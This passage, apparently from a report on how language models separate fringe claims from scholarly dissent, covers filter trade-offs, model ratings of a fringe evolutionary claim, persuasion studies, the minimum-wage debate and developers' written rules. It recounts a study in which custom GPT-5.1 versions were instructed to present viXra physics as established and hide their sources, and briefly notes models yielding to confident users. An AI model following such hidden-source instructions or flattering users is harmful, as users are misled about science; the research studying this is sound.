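The trained models did not need to be asked for several perspectives. The larger one scored 37.4% higher than an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and 19.1% higher than a system that combines several specialised models. Training therefore worked much better than prompting, at least for small models. The scores still fell as the number of perspectives grew, from 54.6 for prompts with five to 42.3 for prompts with ten.

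The training data describe everyday social situations. A language model wrote most of the perspectives on them, and people then reviewed what it wrote. Fu and colleagues had a model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. A model that learns to find five perspectives on every question will do so even when the question is settled.

The reward also has no term for validity. In the example with four defensible positions, an answer that lists A, B and C would earn the same reward as one that adds two indefensible claims, provided those claims differ from everything else in the answer. Coverage and uniqueness would stay the same, but validity would fall from 1 to 0.6. Adding a penalty for indefensible claims would be simple, but someone would first have to decide which claims are indefensible.

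## Excluding fringe claims without excluding scholarly dissent

Any rule for deciding which claims an answer should omit will let some fringe claims through and remove some minority scholarly views. Suppose a model could mention 20 serious minority views and 80 fringe claims about the economy. A loose filter that passes 90% of the serious views and 20% of the fringe claims would show users 18 serious views and 16 fringe claims. A strict filter that passes 50% of the serious views and 2% of the fringe claims would show them 10 serious views and one or two fringe claims.

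Switching from the strict filter to the loose one adds 8 serious views and about 14 fringe claims. The switch is worthwhile only if omitting a serious view does at least 1.8 times as much harm as showing a fringe claim. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, but settling it wouldn't make the filter better at telling the two apart.

In fact, both filters could be the same one with different cutoffs. Suppose the filter gives every claim a score, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The loose and strict pass rates then both imply that the two groups' average scores are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. A new cutoff trades one mistake for the other, while a better criterion moves the averages further apart and can reduce both. At 3 standard deviations, a filter could do this:

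| Filter | Serious views shown (of 20) | Fringe claims shown (of 80) | Fringe share of what users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cutoff | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| Strict cutoff | 10 | 1.6 | 14% |
| Better criterion | 18 | 3.4 | 16% |

In 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Grok soon called itself "MechaHitler". The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) explains in *Consensus machines* that text which describes itself as politically incorrect often contains racist and antisemitic views, and that the model had learned this association. The instruction did ask for evidence, but whether a claim is politically incorrect depends on whom it offends, which is a poor guide to whether it is serious.

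### Two experiments with fringe claims

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested how models rate a fringe claim that borrows from accepted science. The claim, from the work of Frank Salter, a former Max Planck biologist whose book is popular on the far right, is that migration and mixing threaten an evolutionary benefit. It relies on extending an accepted idea, that evolution can favour helping relatives, to whole populations. Scarso and colleagues object that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them, so these groups are not extended families in any useful biological sense.

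They asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate the claim's scientific reliability from 0 to 100 and to reply with only a number. They used the same prompt for two control statements. One was a textbook account of natural selection, which every model rated between 95 and 100 on average. The other claimed that parents who build muscle through exercise have children with stronger muscles, and its average ratings were between 0 and 5.

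The models differed much more on Salter's claim. When Scarso and colleagues tested them through the programming interface (API) in late November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the claim 15, Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 25, GPT-5.1 about 36 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 45. Grok 4 gave it 24, but Grok 4 Fast gave it 70 and Grok 4.1 Fast 75. The Fast versions passed both controls, so weaker knowledge of biology does not by itself explain their higher scores.

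Ratings also changed between dates, and between the API and the website, without any public explanation:

| Model | How the researchers reached it | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Website | Late October to early November 2025 | 10 to 92, average 33 |
| Grok 4 | Website | 8–11 November 2025 | Average 71, almost no variation |
| Grok 4 | API | Both periods | Average 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | API | November 2025 and February 2026 | Average 75 both times |
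| Grok 4.1 Fast | Website | November 2025 | Average 72 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Website | February 2026 | 0 in 13 of 15 runs, otherwise 40 and 42 |

In all 15 runs on the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a number, explaining that a score would lend the statement scientific credibility. Through the API, it always answered 25. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. The successors to both models did not refuse.

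Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response. Refusing avoids giving the claim a misleading score, but a refusal without an explanation leaves users not knowing why the claim fails. A low score is also hard to interpret because the statement mixes accepted and unsupported ideas. If a model gave one third of the statement 90 and the rest 5, the average would be 33, close to many of the scores above. Grok's 75 is harder to explain this way.

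The experiment also can't show whether models distinguish fringe claims from scholarly dissent. The top of its scale was "fully supported by scientific consensus", so a good minority view should also score well below 100. A third control would help, such as a hypothesis that biologists publish data both for and against. If a model scored both that hypothesis and Salter's claim at 25, its scores would be measuring how unpopular the claims are.

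#### Fringe physics in a mainstream voice

*Large language models eroding science understanding* reports that a team including two physicists made a model present fringe physics as established without retraining it. They created two custom versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, and gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative science. They instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

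One version answered five questions about the fine-structure constant, an important number in quantum physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory predicts. The other answered six questions about gravitational waves. The physicists marked every answer out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the custom versions scored between 0 and 2. The gravitational-wave version said that detectors had recorded real signals but that these were not ripples in spacetime. The team members who weren't physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

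The custom versions followed their instructions, so the study provides little evidence of how GPT-5.1 would treat viXra papers it found itself. A harder test would supply mainstream and fringe papers together, with no instructions about which to trust. Repetition might skew the results, because in the earlier experiments with conflicting tables, repeating a social media user's table was enough to outweigh a government source.

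The paper addresses the objection that some viXra physics may turn out to be right. It argues that the danger is the same whoever is right, because users could not tell that somebody had chosen the model's sources. This is a fair answer about secrecy, but it does not explain how a model should recognise the rare outsider who has made a real discovery.

### The benefits of passing on the consensus

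Many people hold economic beliefs that most economists reject, and talking with a language model that presents the economists' view can change their minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six such beliefs, including that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Of 2,414 people, 93% held at least one. The final sample of 2,144 people each discussed one of their beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists without inventing evidence.

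Among people who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About 34% gave up the belief completely or switched to the economists' position. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This version reduced the average change to 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning, and the share who reversed their view to 22%. Participants warned of partisan bias also wrote and argued more. A general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference.

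DiGiuseppe's *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral* reports the same pattern in an earlier pilot with 500 Americans. If people stop believing a model is neutral, it will be less able to correct their mistakes. A model that presents contested findings as settled may therefore become less persuasive on questions where the evidence is strong, though neither experiment tested this.

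The effect of the warnings is well established because the researchers assigned them at random. The 1.20-point change is less certain because everyone in the analysis had agreed at least moderately with a misconception, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether the changes lasted.

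The list of misconceptions also includes some disputable material. One entry is that trade deficits shrink factories and send jobs abroad. Economists have good reasons to reject the idea that a deficit makes a country poorer, but David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that imports from China had eliminated many manufacturing jobs in the parts of America most exposed to them. Another entry is that the federal government should cut spending when it has financial difficulties, but whether it should is partly a matter of values. The consensus on each subject was determined by the model itself.

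The same persuasive skill does much less good on contested questions. Suppose a model changes the minds of 34 in 100 people who reject the majority view. If the majority is right on 95% of the questions, about 32 of them move towards the truth and 2 away from it. If the majority is right on 60%, about 20 move towards the truth and 14 away.

#### A return to shared facts

Hausfather hopes that models will help people agree on basic facts again. He says that training, post-training and web searches all push a model's answers towards the mainstream. A search engine lets people scroll until they find the page they want, whereas a model usually gives one answer. His examples are climate change, vaccines and evolution, where the evidence for the mainstream view is much stronger than it is on colonial institutions.

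The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (dated 3 March 2026 by Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026) that language models return influence to experts after social media had taken it away. He calls the models "a technocratising force" in a passage quoted by Roper (2026) in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* He thinks commercial pressure will sustain this effect, because companies that sell expert-level intelligence lose money and reputation when their products spread falsehoods.

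In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews compares language models with American network television in the 1960s, when three similar news programmes gave most of the country one picture of events. He says the main objection to his own hope is that television produced a "limited and slanted consensus". In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for commentary that favoured the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, the same opinions were unremarkable on television. Matthews is also unsure how often models that flatter their users will divide people instead.

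Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) reviews the evidence for both writers. In one study of 1.6 million fact-check requests on X, the chatbots Grok and Perplexity seldom disagreed strongly. When researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Vox also warns that convergence could make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect or correct, which is the most relevant objection for social science. If every assistant had repeated the 90% debt threshold, fewer people might have thought the spreadsheet worth checking.

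Other critics doubt that convergence will happen. Roper points out that a few companies control the models and have little interest in challenging the powerful. A *Financial Times* analysis found that chatbots nudge people away from extreme views, but UnHerd (2026) called its method questionable at best. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel write that they hope the optimists are right but expect the opposite. Hausfather himself predicts that the strongest models will stay close to the mainstream while weaker, slanted ones serve people who want them.

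### Better signs than credentials

Credentials are a poor way to separate scholarly dissenters from people who make fringe claims, because both groups have them. Salter worked at a Max Planck institute. Qualified scientists wrote most of the papers on viXra, in the usual format of a physics article. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) describes how the French scientist Didier Raoult promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19. When he was challenged on television, Raoult answered that he was a doctor and a scientist. Large randomised trials found that the drug did not help hospital patients. Page predicts in the subtitle that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power", while Williams expects the opposite.

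Physicists mostly reject fringe papers without studying them in detail. According to *Large language models eroding science understanding*, they learn what not to read through years of contact with colleagues, which a model has never had. This saves them a great deal of time, but a field can also use the habit to ignore a good outsider. A model needs signs that it can check in the text:

| Sign | What it reveals | Where it fails |
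|---|---|---|
| Open data | Whether critics can test the result | Both teams in the top-incomes dispute depend on confidential tax records, and anyone can post a spreadsheet |
| Answers to objections | Whether the author has dealt with the strongest contrary evidence | A reply can be long and still evade the point |
| Independent replication | Whether the result depends on one team or one dataset | It can take a decade, and nobody can rerun colonial history |
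| Successful prediction | Whether the idea works on facts its author had not seen | Questions about the distant past offer few chances |

For the last sign, it matters whether a claim came before or after the measurement it matches. Some of the viXra papers offered formulas that combine π, the golden ratio and other numbers to match the fine-structure constant very precisely. But the value was already known, and a persistent author with enough numbers to combine will eventually match almost any value. A formula that correctly gave further digits before anyone had measured them would be a real success.

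Requiring two signs can work better than making one stricter. Suppose 90% of serious minority views come with usable data and 90% answer the main objections, while the figures for fringe claims are 30% and 15%. If the two signs are independent, requiring both would let through 81% of the serious views and 4.5% of the fringe claims. In the example with 20 serious views and 80 fringe claims, users would see about 16 and 4. In practice the signs are correlated, since careful people tend to do both, so the improvement would be smaller.

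Publishing a list of signs of scholarly dissent also makes those signs easier to imitate. If a model gives more weight to claims that come with open data and replies to critics, someone promoting a fringe claim can use another model to produce both with little effort. Of these signs, a reply that only looks like an answer is probably the easiest to fake, while one that actually addresses the objection is probably the hardest, so a model has to read the reply, not just check that it exists.

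#### Card and Krueger on the minimum wage

*A Confusion of Economists?* (1979), by J. R. Kearl and co-authors, reported that 90% of the economists surveyed agreed, some with qualifications, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. David Card and Alan Krueger challenged this view in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). They surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Neighbouring Pennsylvania had not raised its own.

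Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time jobs, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 2.75 jobs per restaurant

The standard error was about 1.4, so the result was strong evidence against a large loss of jobs but weak evidence for a gain. Most of the 2.75 difference came from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania. If something had hurt restaurants there but not affected New Jersey, the comparison would be misleading.

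Many economists were hostile to Card and Krueger's work. James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1996 that no self-respecting economist would claim that a higher minimum wage increases employment, just as no physicist would claim that water runs uphill. A filter based on credentials would have given contradictory answers, because Card and Krueger were both professors at Princeton but a large majority of their profession, including famous economists, disagreed with them.

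The other signs would have worked better, though some sooner than others. Card and Krueger shared their data, and their article discussed rival explanations for their result. When David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records to argue in 2000 that employment had fallen in New Jersey, Card and Krueger replied in the same issue with government payroll data that showed little or no effect. A filter that required open data and answers to critics could have admitted their view almost at once.

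A filter that required independent replication would have excluded it for years. One of the broadest later tests, *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders* (2010) by Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state lines and found no detectable loss of jobs. Another, *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019) by Doruk Cengiz and co-authors, studied 138 state increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs barely changed. These increases were also a rough test of prediction, because the old consensus implied that many of them would cause visible job losses.

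The quick signs are therefore better for deciding whether to mention a view, and the slow ones for deciding how much weight to give it. In 1995, a fair answer about raising the minimum wage would have been that most economists expected job losses, but one careful study of a moderate increase had found none.

Card shared the 2021 Nobel prize, but the question remains contested. Neumark and Peter Shirley's review of American research, *Myth or Measurement* (2022), found that about 79% of the studies' preferred estimates were negative. The case also favors the criteria, because Card and Krueger's work is famous for having survived. A fairer test would take a hundred dissenting papers from 1994, have judges apply the four signs without knowing what happened next, and count how many of the selected papers other researchers still took seriously twenty years later.

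### Due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's editors have faced this problem for more than twenty years, and their main answer is a rule called *due weight*. An article should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public believe it. Editors should be able to cite standard reference works for a majority view and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view with an extremely small following doesn't belong in a general article, though it may deserve an article of its own.

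A model could easily adopt that last distinction. It doesn't need to mention the claim that the ledgers are forgeries when someone asks whether libraries raised wages. If someone asks about the forgery claim, the model should explain it and the evidence against it, which is more useful than refusing to answer.

The rule exists to prevent *false balance*, which is giving opposing views similar space when the evidence or expert support is lopsided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied climate change coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it, long after most climate scientists had accepted a human role.

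Stating the numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between the questions on which economists agreed and those on which they were split, even though they had the exact vote counts. An answer that reports a 70-20-10 split but gives each camp an equally vivid paragraph could therefore still leave readers thinking that the field is evenly divided, so the length of the explanations has to reflect the split as well.

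Due weight has the opposite weakness when a view's prominence doesn't match the evidence for it. Far more authors have cited the settler-mortality article than Albouy's comment on it. If emphasis were proportional to those citations, his criticism would get about 2% of it, although half the specialists surveyed leaned towards him. Citing a paper isn't the same as agreeing with it, but the Wikipedia rule measures prominence in print.

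In *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse describes trying to correct a Wikipedia article on the 1886 Haymarket bombing, which claimed that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants to the bomb. He knew from the trial records that the prosecution had presented a great deal. Editors reversed his changes because most published histories said otherwise, and one editor told him that a single book, even his own, was only a minority view.

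The editors had a reason, since an encyclopedia that let anyone overrule historians by citing archives would fill with misreadings. A model can do more than a volunteer editor with limited time, because it can read the trial transcript when somebody supplies it. It should then be able to report that most histories give one account, that a specialist disputes it, and that the transcript supports the specialist.

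### Written rules for models

The rules a developer writes for a model affect whether it follows the majority or the evidence when it answers questions about economics. Anthropic is the clearest about conflicts between the two, because its January 2026 constitution puts evidence ahead of official opinion. If Claude had existed in 1995, it should have become less confident that minimum wages destroy jobs after reading Card and Krueger, whatever most economists thought.

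The main risk of that rule is that it depends on the model's judgement of evidence. The experiments on wording and user pressure showed that models often overstate findings and sometimes yield to a confident user. If a model wrongly identifies a flaw in the official position, it could use the same passage to justify a fringe claim. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants from Claude and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match, so it is not evidence of what users get.

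OpenAI's October 2025 text had no rule for cases where acceptance favours one view and evidence favours another. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values behind the October 2026 version. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

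For a contested finding, the first two values favour telling users about the dispute and the reasons for it. Professional norms are more ambiguous, because a profession may consider it responsible to tell outsiders its majority view. As summarised, the five values don't place expert or official opinion above evidence, but they also don't cover what to do when the two conflict. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One such case is a question on which most economists hold one view and a new dataset supports another.

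DiGiuseppe and Robison cite President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, as an example of AI's entry into party politics. The order sets two principles for the models the US government buys. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

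The first principle suits contested questions well. The literature on inequality and growth contains reliable but contradictory information, so a model that presented one side as settled would break the rule. The order does not tell models to adopt the position of the government or any scientific body.

The second principle is harder to apply to social science. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers publish data for and against claims about both. A model that accurately reported the evidence on hiring discrimination might satisfy the first principle and still seem to an official to violate the second.

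Enforcement could also matter more than wording. An agency can end a contract for non-compliance and charge the vendor for removing the model. If the evidence contradicted the government's claims about tariffs or immigration, the government would have an interest in how it judged the model's neutrality. A developer can avoid that risk by making the model's answers vague, which Anthropic's rules treat as dishonest.

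These passages from Anthropic, OpenAI and the executive order include instructions for a model to respect evidence or admit uncertainty, but none for recognising a dissenting view that deserves attention. Developers could add the four signs to their rules, with worked examples from real disputes. The New Jersey study would be a good example if the account stopped in 1994, before anyone knew how the argument would develop.
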